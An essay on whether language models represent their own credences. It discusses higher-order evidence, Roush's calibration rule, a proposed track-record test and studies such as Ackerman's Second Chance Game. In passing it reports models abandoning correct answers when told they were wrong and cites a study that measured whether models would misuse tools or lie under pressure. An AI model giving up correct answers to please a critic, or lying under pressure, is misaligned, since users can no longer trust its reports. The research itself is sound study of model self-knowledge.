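A system can also store a reason without having a belief about a belief. For example, a spreadsheet stores which cells a total depends on, so the total changes when one of those cells does, but we wouldn't say the spreadsheet has a view about why the total is 12.

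A record of one's reasons matters more when the evidence is gone. Suppose a woman read about a medicine years ago and remembers only that it is unsafe. She now learns that one of the trials was fraudulent. She can't review the evidence she has forgotten, so she needs to know whether her belief rested on that trial. A language model is in the same position with anything it learned in training, because the original text isn't in its context. If a user tells it that a certain paper was fraudulent, it can't reread everything else it learned on the subject. But it may well have learned what the paper was famous for claiming and how many other studies agreed, and it could revise sensibly from those facts without a record of where its own belief came from.

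## Which revisions would need a representation of one's own belief?

Most of the tests so far gave models news about things like coins, drugs and candidates. A more telling test would use information that bears on a question only through what the model itself believes. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, "Your answers about capital cities are often wrong" comes close. It contains nothing about Australia, and it matters only because the model has a belief about the answer. "The Australian parliament has moved to Melbourne" doesn't qualify, because it gives every reader a reason to doubt that Canberra is the capital.

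### The sleepless doctor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates higher-order evidence with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor has just diagnosed an embolism, a blocked blood vessel, when somebody points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should presumably become less sure of her diagnosis and check her work, but her lack of sleep doesn't make an embolism less likely. If a well-rested colleague had reached the same diagnosis from the same test results, the news about her sleep would give him no reason to doubt it.

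Evidence can also undermine other evidence without being about a particular person. If a cloth looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you should trust its appearance less, and so should everyone else who sees it. The news about the doctor's sleep undermines only the conclusions she drew herself.

Topey discusses a similar case in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location*. Aisha, a pilot, works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airstrip. She then learns that she has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, and that pilots with hypoxia get such calculations right only half the time. Her hypoxia doesn't directly affect how much fuel there is, and it matters only to reasoning she does while she has it. At home the night before, she could suppose that she would be hypoxic during the flight and still trust a calculation she did that evening.

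Some philosophers think Aisha shouldn't become less confident, because her calculation was in fact correct and she should go on believing what her evidence supports. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes another view, that someone like her may rationally keep the belief while judging that it is unjustified. So if a model learns that it is unreliable and still keeps its answer, it may still have a belief about its belief. We can learn more from how its revisions vary from question to question.

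The doctor's change of mind isn't a very demanding test either. Like the eyewitness with the written statement, she could read her diagnosis off the patient's chart and trust it less without knowing how sure of it she was.

A doctor who does know this might drop her shaky diagnoses and keep the firm ones, but so might a doctor who doesn't, because firm beliefs are harder to shift anyway. Agolli imagines an AI agent that has reached a thousand conclusions. A reliable evaluator warns that each of them is probably badly reasoned, and is right about 900. An internal signal is present in 95% of the well-reasoned cases and 5% of the badly reasoned ones, and the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It keeps 140 conclusions, of which 95 (68%) are well reasoned, compared with 10% of the original thousand. Agolli stipulates that the part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions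 are justified has no access to the signal. As Agolli acknowledges, nobody has shown that any current system works like this, but the example shows that an agent could respond selectively to a warning without basing its response on a judgement about itself.

### Roush's rule

A better test would use evidence that leads a model to the wrong answer if its credence affects what it says directly, without the model representing that credence. Sherrilyn Roush proposed a rule in 2009 that suggests what this evidence could be. Under this rule, you treat yourself like a measuring instrument. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees whenever the temperature is 18, you should believe it's 18 when you see a reading of 20.

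Let $P(q)$ be a person's credence in a claim $q$, and let $\mathrm{PR}$ stand for objective probability, which we can estimate from how often such claims turn out to be true. Suppose that when the person's credence in $q$ is $x$, the objective probability of $q$ is $y$. Roush's rule is that someone who learns this about themselves should change their credence to $y$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(q)=P\big(q\mid P(q)=x\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{PR}(q\mid P(q)=x)=y\big)=y.$$

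The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the rule follows from more familiar ones. If my credence in $q$ is $x$, and the objective probability of $q$ when my credence is $x$ is $y$, then the objective probability of $q$ seems to be $y$. According to David Lewis's Principal Principle, my credence should match what I take the objective probability to be, so it should be $y$. Conditionalization then turns this into a rule for revising my credence.

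The rule can raise a credence as well as lower it. A weather forecaster who learns that it rains on 90% of the days when her credence in rain is 0.6 should become more confident. She might also be underconfident at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.9, in which case she has to know what her credence was to find the right correction. This makes the rule more demanding than the doctor's case. (Anna, whose credence in rain stayed at 0.7 whatever she supposed it to be, had no information about her reliability. Roush's rule is for people who do.)

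### A track-record test

Roush's rule suggests a test for language models. Suppose researchers find, by asking in separate conversations, that a model has a credence of 0.9 that a certain battle took place in 1643 and a credence of 0.6 that a certain poet was born in Lyon. In a new conversation, they tell it that on questions of this kind:

- the answers it held with a credence of 0.9 have been right 60% of the time;
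- the answers it held with a credence of 0.6 have been right 90% of the time.

They don't tell the model how sure it is of either answer. They then ask, in separate copies of this conversation, how probable it is that the battle took place in 1643 and that the poet was born in Lyon. By Roush's rule, the model's credence about the battle should fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and its credence about the poet should rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Nothing in the record is about battles or poets, so the model needs some way of telling how sure it is of each answer to choose the right line.

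A model would fail this test if it responded to the bad news by lowering every credence by the same proportion. Cutting each by a third, for example, would bring its credence about the battle to the correct 0.6, but would lower its credence about the poet to 0.4 when it should rise. More generally, if the record makes a model more cautious about everything, the model will still be more confident about the battle than about the poet, and to pass it has to reverse that order.

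One credence could fall and the other rise even if the model had no representation of either. If the record covers equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the model has been right 75% of the time overall. A model that did not represent its own credences could give 0.75 for every answer, which would lower the first credence and raise the second. A model that did represent them would also give 0.75 both times if it weighted them equally with the record, since 0.75 is halfway between 0.9 and 0.6. To separate these two cases, researchers could repeat the test with a record on which the answers held at 0.9 were right 90% of the time and those held at 0.6 were right 60% of the time. The overall success rate would be the same, so the first model would give 0.75 again, while the second would give 0.9 and 0.6.

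### The nearest experiments

No study appears to have run this test on language models, so for now it is a proposal. The most similar experiment is in *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which showed models their own record. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini each played fifty rounds of a game in which they answered a multiple-choice question and said how confident they were. An answer given with 90% confidence earned 55 points if it was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. At 99% confidence, a right answer earned 60 points and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then gave each model new questions on other subjects, preceded by its whole history.

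The history alone reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.311 to 0.279. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced it to 0.166, and the two together reduced it to 0.130. The history also included a running label such as "OVERCONFIDENT", so a model could improve by lowering all its confidence ratings. In o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, the history made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fang and colleagues report no comparison in which a model received another model's history, so we can't tell whether it mattered whose history it was.

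Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found something close to a uniform drop in confidence. They offered each model nine programming jobs in turn, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose jobs so that each model could do about half of them, and left its earlier attempts and results in the context. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the jobs, which raised its profits, but it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 went on accepting almost as many as before. Even by the ninth offer, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time.

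People seem to do somewhat better. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people who expected to get 18 questions right, but got 15, would typically estimate afterwards that they had got about 16. The language models didn't adjust their estimates this way.

Feedback can also affect confidence in odd ways. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell if they had perceived an item or only imagined it. In one version of the task, they were very slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones without feedback, and very slightly less confident with it. This means that a reversal after feedback isn't enough to show that a model has used its record. Comparing two records, as above, is safer.

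### What each explanation predicts

A model might appear to know its own credence because it can guess it from the question. To find out, the test needs questions that look harder or easier than they are for this model. Suppose the question about the battle looks hard, although the model's credence is 0.9, and the question about the poet looks easy, although its credence is 0.6. In a further version, the researchers add a false remark to the conversation, according to which the model was 60% sure about the battle and 90% sure about the poet. Given the original record, the main explanations predict these final credences:

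| Explanation | Battle (0.9, looks hard) | Poet (0.6, looks easy) | With the false remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to its credence | 0.75 if it uses the overall average, 0.6 if it cuts everything by a third | 0.75 or 0.4 | no change |
| Guesses its credence from how hard the question looks | 0.9 | 0.6 | no change |
| Reads its credence from the transcript | as with no access, since there is nothing to read | as with no access | 0.9 and 0.6 |
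| Second-order representation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9, unless it trusts the remark more |

A model that guesses its confidence from a question's difficulty would estimate that it was 60% sure about the battle, apply the wrong line of the record and end up at 0.9, where it started. It would then look as if it had ignored the record. So the researchers would also need pairs of questions that look equally hard, since such a model would give the same answer for both.

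The last row gives the prediction for a model that relies fully on the record and applies Roush's rule. A model could represent its own beliefs without doing either, so passing the test would be stronger evidence for such a representation than failing would be against it.

### Controls

The original credence has to be measured in a separate context, so that the record can't influence it and the model can't read the result later. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study of how models decide whether to answer a question. They first measured confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions without the option to decline, then asked the same questions with that option. The track-record test would need several measurements for each question, because two runs of the same model can arrive at different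 beliefs.

Those measurements shouldn't all be self-reports. Roush gives the example of a racketeer's wife who says sincerely that her husband is just a businessman, although deep down she doesn't believe it. If a credence is a disposition to act, how someone bets can be better evidence of it than what they say. Researchers could use only questions on which a model's token probabilities, stated probabilities and choices between bets roughly agree.

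To control for difficulty, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question twenty times, with the options in different orders, and recorded how often it was right. They also measured how easy it was to find relevant text and how the questions differed in topic and wording. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as these other factors on whether models declined to answer. That counts against the idea that the models were only reacting to how hard the questions looked. But GPT-4o's accuracy on a question doesn't directly measure how hard the question looks, so for the track-record test one would also want people or other models to rate that.

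Suppose next that the researchers give the model exactly the same record but describe it as belonging to a very different system. This record has little bearing on the model's own reliability, so its credences should hardly change. If they change as much as before, the model may be treating the percentages as instructions, or simply be repeating numbers it has just read. The other system does need to be quite different, since two models that learned from similar text may well make similar mistakes. (Experiments that attribute a model's own answer to another model raise further problems.)

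An outside predictor shows how much can be worked out from the question alone. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer a question correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own accuracy. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

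These results measure whether an answer is correct, not how firmly the model holds it. For the track-record test, the outside predictor should learn from examples of the model's past credences and then predict which line of the record applies to each new question. If the predictor does this as well as the model, the model's success is not evidence of privileged access, though the model might still represent its own credence.

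Rewording the prompt guards against success that depends on details of the text. As we saw, a line break can change how much Llama-3.1-8B learns from coin tosses. In this test, a model might find "0.9" in the record and copy the number next to it. Describing some of the credences in words, such as "answers you were almost certain of", and giving the results as "six out of ten" rather than 60% would help. The order of the lines should vary too.

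The test should also compare answers with and without written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can write "I'm about 90% sure of this", look up the line for 90% and answer 60%. After the first step, its credence is in the transcript, where anyone can read it. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after they reason. After reasoning, the trained models became more confident mainly on the questions they went on to get right, so the second estimate must draw on the reasoning or the answer. That makes it weaker evidence of what the model could detect in itself beforehand.

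Researchers could change the first "90%" to "60%" and see whether the final answer changes with it, as Qwen3.8-27B's predictions followed its miscounts of coin tosses. If it does, the rest of the reasoning depends on the written number, and only how the model chose that number could reveal anything about second-order belief.

Without written reasoning, the model has to find its credence and apply the record in one go, which may be too hard. To check this, researchers could tell it that it is 90% sure about the battle. If it still can't use the record, they can't infer from its failure on the real test whether it represents its own credence. They would also have to switch off hidden reasoning. Barkan and colleagues did this so that models couldn't solve a programming task before predicting whether they would succeed at it.

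### If the model recognises the test

A record in which less confident answers are more reliable is so strange that a model may well guess that it is in an experiment. Models are trained on a lot of philosophy, and many of those that judged Moore's sentences mentioned Moore by name. A model might likewise recognise Roush's rule and give the textbook answer.

Recognition is less of a problem here than with Moore's paradox, because a model can't pick the right line of the record from the rule alone. The greater danger is that it will treat the record as fake and ignore it, and so fail the test even if it represents its own credences well.

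One solution is to make the record true. Researchers could combine questions about popular misconceptions, on which the model is often confidently wrong, with obscure questions on which its hesitant guesses are usually right. On this set, the model's confident answers might really be wrong more often than its hesitant ones. But the model could then learn to distrust any answer that sounds like a popular misconception, without consulting its credence. A true record is more believable but makes it harder to rule out that the model is guessing from the question, so it would make sense to run the test with both true and invented records.

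### Could a first-order mechanism pass any test?

Even if a model passes a belief-revision test with every control in place, a developer could have trained it to pass, and the training may have produced a first-order mechanism that involves no beliefs about beliefs.

Training can produce confidence that looks like self-knowledge. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models medical cases and other questions with varying amounts of evidence, and measured how often each model answered correctly from each set of evidence. They then trained each model so that its probability of answering, rather than asking for more information, matched that success rate. The training reduced the average squared error of the models' confidence by up to 60%. Afterwards the models could judge fairly well whether they had enough information to answer, but they might have done so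 by learning, for example, that diagnosing a tired patient requires blood tests, which is a belief about diagnosis rather than about their own beliefs.

The same paper explains why good average confidence can be misleading. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly 20% of the time from the medical history alone and 80% when it also has the blood tests. If it is 50% confident in both cases, its confidence matches its accuracy on average but is useless for deciding whether to order the tests. Similarly, a model in the track-record test could get the average right by reporting 0.75 for every question.

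A developer could train a model on thousands of invented records. If the model learned only which kinds of question go with which answer, it should fail on new questions whose appearance is a poor guide to its credence. But it might instead learn to compare its credence with the descriptions in the record and apply the line that fits. That mechanism is less clearly first-order, because a model that matches its own credence to the words "answers you held at 0.9" resembles the reflective program mentioned earlier, which can obtain descriptions of its own values. It doesn't matter that the model acquired this ability through training, since people have to learn things too.

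Even so, the model might not meet the whole working standard, which requires a state that can be wrong about the belief. If the credence selects the line directly, the model can't be mistaken about that credence. The model's errors would therefore be more informative than its successes. Suppose it consistently uses the 0.6 line for particular answers that it holds at 0.9 by every other measure, and also offers to double-check those answers. That would be some reason to think it is acting on a mistaken view of its own credence.

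Agolli proposes a test of whether an agent's judgement about its belief is separate from the belief. Researchers would first keep a warning the same and alter the internal signal that determines whether the agent keeps its conclusion. They would then leave the signal alone and vary how reliable the source of the warning is. If the first change affects only what the agent continues to believe, and the second affects only whether it judges the belief to be justified, the belief and the judgement probably depend on different states.

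A more general form of the objection is that for any finite set of answers, some first-order mechanism could produce them all, even if that mechanism is just an enormous list of what to say in each situation. This is equally true of people, as we saw with George, the self-blind man whose behaviour never reveals his self-blindness. If it were enough to dismiss the evidence, no behaviour could be evidence of second-order belief in anyone. We can still ask which explanation of the behaviour needs the fewest special assumptions.

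This is a reason to use several tests that have little in common. After the track-record test, for instance, researchers could ask a model to choose three of its ten answers to look up, predict how much contrary evidence would change its mind, or reconsider an earlier answer that it can't see, as in the Second Chance Game. A trick that works with track records is unlikely to help with all of these. If a model trained on only one of the tests did well on all of them, a single state representing its credence would begin to look like the simpler explanation.

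But low credence may directly make a model look an answer up, just as it may directly make it hedge. Success on several tests is therefore stronger evidence when the same credence must have opposite effects. Suppose a model has read the upside-down record and may then look up three answers. It should choose from the answers it holds at 0.9, because those are most likely to be wrong. If low credence directly prompted it to check, it would look up the answers it holds at 0.6 instead. If a model had trained only on stating probabilities and chose correctly the first time it could look things up, its choice would be hard to explain without some representation of its own credence.

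There is little evidence so far that models can carry such a skill from one task to another. In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether these abilities are general or task-specific. Xiao and colleagues found that what a model had learned about predicting which answers are correct carried over well to other models' answers but less well to new sets of questions. We would expect this if the model had mainly learned which questions language models find hard.

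## Can a model correct an answer that it gave but cannot see?

The track-record test is only a proposal, but a simpler experiment along the same lines exists. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman (2025) told models that an earlier answer of theirs was wrong, without showing them the answer, and asked for a different one. Ackerman described the game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

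Suppose you retake a test you took long ago. You've forgotten your answers, but you have a list of the questions you got wrong. For each of those, you could give an answer other than the first one that comes to mind. The list contains no facts about chemistry or history, so it helps you only if you can work out what you answered before.

### How the game works

Ackerman first gave each model a baseline test and recorded its answers. The questions came from GPQA, which has 447 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleMC, which has 500 factual questions with plausible wrong options written by Claude Opus 4. Ackerman also used short-answer versions of both. The models got between 30% and 75% of the multiple-choice questions right.

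Ackerman then showed the model one of these questions again in a fresh context, with its earlier answer blanked out and the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." The message appeared even when the earlier answer was right. The model succeeded if it gave any answer except its baseline one, even if it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Models also change their answers for no good reason. In the Delegate Game, another experiment in the paper, nearly 30% of the answers that models gave differed from the baseline, although nothing in the prompt called for a change. To measure this background rate, Ackerman ran a neutral version of the Second Chance Game with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If $c_{\text{game}}$ and $c_{\text{neutral}}$ are the shares of answers that a model changes in the two versions, its score is

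$$\text{normalised change rate}=\frac{c_{\text{game}}-c_{\text{neutral}}}{1-c_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after the bad news. The bad news adds 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.5. A model that changed every answer after the bad news would score 1, and one that changed equally many answers after each message would score 0.

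Hiding the model's answer from it matters because models tend to obey criticism. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model that could see its first answer. When told that the answer was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, depending on the stage of training, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seems to have treated the criticism as an instruction rather than as evidence. A model that can see it wrote "B" can obey by writing any other letter, but in the Second Chance Game it first has to work out which letter to avoid.

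### What the bad news is worth

Suppose a model's credences in four options, A to D, are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If it knows that it chose A and learns that its answer was wrong, it should rule out A and divide each of the other credences by their sum, 0.5. This gives 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D.

Now suppose that the wrong answer came from another agent, which picks A, B, C and D with those same probabilities whatever the truth is. If A is right, the agent had a 50% chance of getting it wrong. If B is right, the chance was 70%, because the agent picks B only 30% of the time. In general, if the model's credence in option $i$ is $p_i$ and the agent picks it with probability $q_i$, Bayes's rule gives

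$$P(i\mid\text{the agent was wrong})=\frac{p_i(1-q_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-q_j)}.$$

For A, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and for B it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Dividing by the total of 0.635 gives credences of about 0.39, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.07. A is less likely than before but still the most likely answer, because the agent may well have chosen a different wrong answer. So being told that the answer was wrong should make the model switch if it knows that the answer was A, but not if it knows only that the answer came from an agent like this one.

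That looks like a neat way to detect self-knowledge, but it depends heavily on how predictable the other agent is. The table adds an agent that picks A 90% of the time (and otherwise picks B, C and D in the same proportions as before) and one that guesses at random:

| Source of the wrong answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, which knows it chose A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
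| An agent with the same probabilities | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| An agent that picks A 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| An agent that guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If the wrong answer came from the agent that picks A 90% of the time, the model should give up A almost as firmly as if it had chosen A itself. B overtakes A once the agent picks A more than about 56% of the time. A student whose teacher tells the class "most of you got this wrong" can reason the same way. She drops the tempting answer because it is tempting, even if she doesn't remember whether she chose it.

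A model in the Second Chance Game could do this too. If it judges that almost anyone would say A, it can infer that the unseen wrong answer was probably A. This inference would rely on a belief about how plausible the options look in general, so the model wouldn't need any information about itself.

Models do give very similar answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for a single word in each of 96 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and in 28 categories one answer made up at least 80% of the total. The models also tended to agree on the runner-up. When they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time. These prompts have no wrong answers, and models may well agree less on hard science questions. But where they do agree, a model could guess its own first and second choices by considering what models generally say.

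### The missing control

Researchers could separate self-knowledge from general plausibility by still telling the model that an answer was wrong, but saying that another agent gave it. If the model drops its favourite option just as often in this version, we don't need self-knowledge to explain why it drops that option in the Second Chance Game. The "lost in transmission" message can't test this, because it only shows how often the model changes its answer without being told that anything was wrong. Ackerman reports no version in which another agent gave the wrong answer.

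The choice of agent would matter. A model may be right to drop its favourite answer on hearing that another language model was wrong, since the two probably chose the same one. Someone who guessed at random would be a better comparison, because their mistake should not change the model's credences at all. If the model still dropped its favourite, it would be reacting to the word "incorrect" rather than to what the news implies.

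Questions on which a model has an unusual favourite answer would also help. When Parikh asked Claude Fable 5 eight times to name a cheese, it said gouda every time, while most models say cheddar. A researcher could tell it in a fresh context that its earlier answer had been lost, and ask for a different cheese from the one it had named. If it relied on what models generally say, it would avoid cheddar and might well say gouda again. If Claude Fable 5 reliably avoided gouda, it would have to be using something specific to itself.

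### What the models did

The study covers models released between February 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Sonnet to GPT-5. Many of them changed their answers more often after the bad news than after the neutral message, and larger or more recent models were more likely to do so. But even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. (An interim report on fewer models, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, put it at a quarter.)

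Ackerman considers three strategies that could raise a model's change rate without any self-knowledge. It might pick an option at random, pick one that it finds implausible, or add noise to its decision. Each has a test:

- A model that picks at random should do no better than chance on the questions that it got wrong at baseline.
- A model that picks implausible options shouldn't favour the option that came second at baseline.
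- A model that adds noise should spread its probability more evenly over the options than it did at baseline. Researchers measure this spread as entropy.

All the models with a raised change rate passed the first test. In the interim report's results for the second, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it moved to its original second choice 57% of the time on GPQA and 71% on SimpleMC. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 73%. With three options left, chance would be 33%.

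Two of the tests require token probabilities, so Ackerman could run the full set on only some of the models:

| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | passed every test | passed every test |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning | passed every test | no raised change rate |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | may have added noise | may have added noise |
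| Gemini 2 Flash | no raised change rate | may have added noise |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite with reasoning | may have picked implausible options | may have picked implausible options |
| DeepSeek Chat | no raised change rate | may have picked implausible options |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no raised change rate | no raised change rate |

Only the three OpenAI models passed everything on both sets of questions. Ackerman suggests that something in OpenAI's later stages of training may be responsible.

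The noise test is arguably too strict. Suppose a model has credences of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in four answers, and correctly rules out its first choice. Its credences in the other three become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. This spread is much more even and so has higher entropy, which means a model that correctly identifies its earlier answer can look as if it had added noise. Ackerman accepts that higher entropy is compatible with self-knowledge. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 failed only this test, so they may have done the same thing as the OpenAI models.

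A bigger problem is that none of the three tests controls for general plausibility. A model that drops A because A is a common mistake will also move mostly to B, its own second choice, as the third row of the earlier table shows. It will do better than chance on the questions it first got wrong, without adding noise. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could have passed all three tests this way.

### More doubt, more changes

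One finding does not fit well with the idea of self-knowledge. Ackerman reasons that people who can simulate their own answers would fail to change their answer only when they weren't sure what they would have said. With four options, they would then repeat it by chance one time in four, so they should change at least 75% of the time, and most reliably when they had been certain. All the models fell well short of 75%, and they changed more often when their baseline probabilities were more evenly spread, meaning they had been less certain.

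*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* had found the opposite in a smaller group of models, which is a reason for some caution. But Ackerman notes that *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), which also hid a model's first answer from it, found the same pattern as the final paper.

The pattern is easy to explain without self-knowledge. Suppose the bad news halves the weight the model gives to the leading option. A model that favors one option by 0.5 to 0.3 would then switch, because 0.25 is less than 0.3, while a model that favors it by 0.94 to 0.03 would keep its answer, because 0.47 is still more than 0.03. Doubtful answers are also easier to overturn by any means, including a change of wording, so some of these changes would probably have happened after the neutral message too.

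A model that knew its own answer could behave like this if it didn't entirely trust the message, which was in fact false whenever the model had been right. Suppose it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the researchers would call a right answer wrong. If its credence in its original answer, A, was 0.5, the weight on A falls to 0.05, compared with 0.3 for B, so it should switch. If its credence was 0.94, the weight on A falls to 0.094, which is still more than the 0.03 for B. A sensible model would therefore keep its firmest answers. But the instruction in the game is to give a different answer, not the one the model now believes, so an obedient model that knew what it had said would change anyway. The finding doesn't rule out self-knowledge, but it does count against the simple picture in which a model works out what it said and then avoids it.

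### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Second Chance Game on models from 2026. The closest test is a different game by the same researcher, described in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*. Ackerman (2026) gave 28 models written scenes in which players put objects into containers and move them around. The model is one of the players, and at the end it may have to name what is in one of the containers, such as a bag. If it left the room while others were still there, somebody may have swapped the contents, so it should give up half a point to ask its teammate. If it saw the last move, it should pass.

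When the models had to act without writing out their reasoning, none did notably better than chance. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 also answered only 52.5% of direct questions about their own knowledge correctly, but at least 98% of those about their teammate's knowledge. GPT-4o, one of the three models that passed every test in the Second Chance Game, got 62.5% right on its own knowledge. When they could write out their reasoning, some models did as well as the ten people who played.

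This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the new game doesn't require access to anything inside the model. Anyone who reads the scene can see that the player left too early. The models seem to have trouble applying to themselves a rule that they readily apply to a teammate, but they manage it once they can write the steps down.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the central question of the Second Chance Game. The researchers asked models to predict their own output without written reasoning, for example by naming the fifth word of the reply they would give to a prompt. On average across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The Second Chance Game lacks such a comparison between self and others, and the result here suggests that models have some privileged access to themselves.

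In another of Naphade and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after thinking it through. Its predictions came closer to its considered choices than its snap decisions did, so it wasn't just reporting a snap decision. But it may not have been thinking about itself either. Asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction made it draw more evenly on different parts of the text, which Naphade and colleagues conjecture led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking a model to predict its choice may partly just make it think harder about the dilemma.

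*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) ran a version of the missing control on self-reports. It asked models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and compared their predictions with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. But the models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28, and the most advanced models showed no detectable advantage in predicting themselves.

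The two studies can both be right. A model may have some access to the next few words it will write but none to its general habits. The Second Chance Game is more like predicting the next few words, since the model could go through the question again and see which answer it leans towards. But *Strangers to Themselves* shows how easily a general theory of AI assistants can pass for self-knowledge. Asking about AI models in general would guard against this, and would be easy to add to the Second Chance Game.

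### Predicting an answer and believing that one believes it

Suppose a model still avoided its own earlier answers under all these controls. Ackerman describes this as the model assessing its own beliefs or, alternatively, predicting what it would say, but these are different. A quiz contestant with a credence of 0.4 in Melbourne and 0.2 in each of three other cities will say "Melbourne" if she has to answer. She can predict that she will, even though she neither believes that Melbourne is Australia's capital nor believes that she believes it. Many baseline answers to GPQA were presumably guesses like hers.

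Conversely, when a word is on the tip of your tongue, you believe that you know it but can't predict what you'll say. Ackerman uses this comparison to explain why the models that judge their confidence well aren't always the ones that do well in the Second Chance Game.

A model could make the prediction by starting to answer as usual, reaching a point where B is the leading answer, and then avoiding whichever answer leads because the message asks for a different one. People do something similar in a party game where they have to name a city other than the first one that comes to mind. Someone who thinks of Paris and so says Rome has used a fact about themselves that nobody else could see, but they needn't have formed any belief about their beliefs.

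This is the self-simulation that Singh and colleagues raised as an objection to the work of Binder, Chua and colleagues. It would give a model privileged access, at least over an observer who can't run the model again. But it wouldn't meet the working standard, because B's lead alone would explain the result and nothing else could misrepresent that lead.

One might reply that turning "B" into "not B" takes an extra step, which requires the model to register what it was going to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses similar reasoning for a different task. If a model can say whether it notices any unexpected thoughts, rather than just expressing one, it must have internally recognised that it was having one. The paper treats this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

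An extra step can be very simple, though. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be right nearly every time, but we could fully explain it as a trigger. In the Second Chance Game, a rule that lowers the probability of the leading option would be enough. This rule responds to the model's inclination without representing it as a belief or as the model's own.

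Mistakes about its own answer would be more revealing. Suppose a model answers B in nearly every fresh context, but after being told its answer was wrong, it moves away from C, as if it thought it had said C. If it also named C when a researcher asked what it had probably answered, it would seem to be acting on a false view of itself, and a rule that suppresses the leading option couldn't explain that. The change rate can't identify such cases, because the mistake counts as a success if the model ends up at A and looks like a simple failure to revise if it stays at B. For models that return token probabilities, researchers could check which option becomes less probable after the model is told it was wrong.

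## Do models treat their own earlier answers differently from another's?

The Second Chance Game always hides a model's earlier answer from it. To test whether a model treats an answer differently because the answer is its own, researchers also have to show it the answer and vary who is said to have given it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) did both. Most of the models it tested stuck to answers they could see but gave up hidden ones too easily when another model disagreed.

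### A quiz about latitudes

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers made each wrong option by adding or subtracting half the correct latitude, and the model chose correctly about three-quarters of the time.

A second prompt then repeated the question and varied three things:

- It either showed the model's first answer ("My answer is b") or had "xx" in its place.
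- It gave advice from another language model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was also blanked out.
- It put the other model's accuracy at anything from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%.

The other model was fictional, so the researchers could write its responses to fit each condition. They tested Gemma on 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations, and each time it could keep or change its first answer.

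The researchers measured the model's credence in each option from its token probabilities. They scaled the raw probabilities, which were too extreme, to fit how often the model was right. They recorded the first answer and its credence separately, so the model had no record of either when the answer was hidden.

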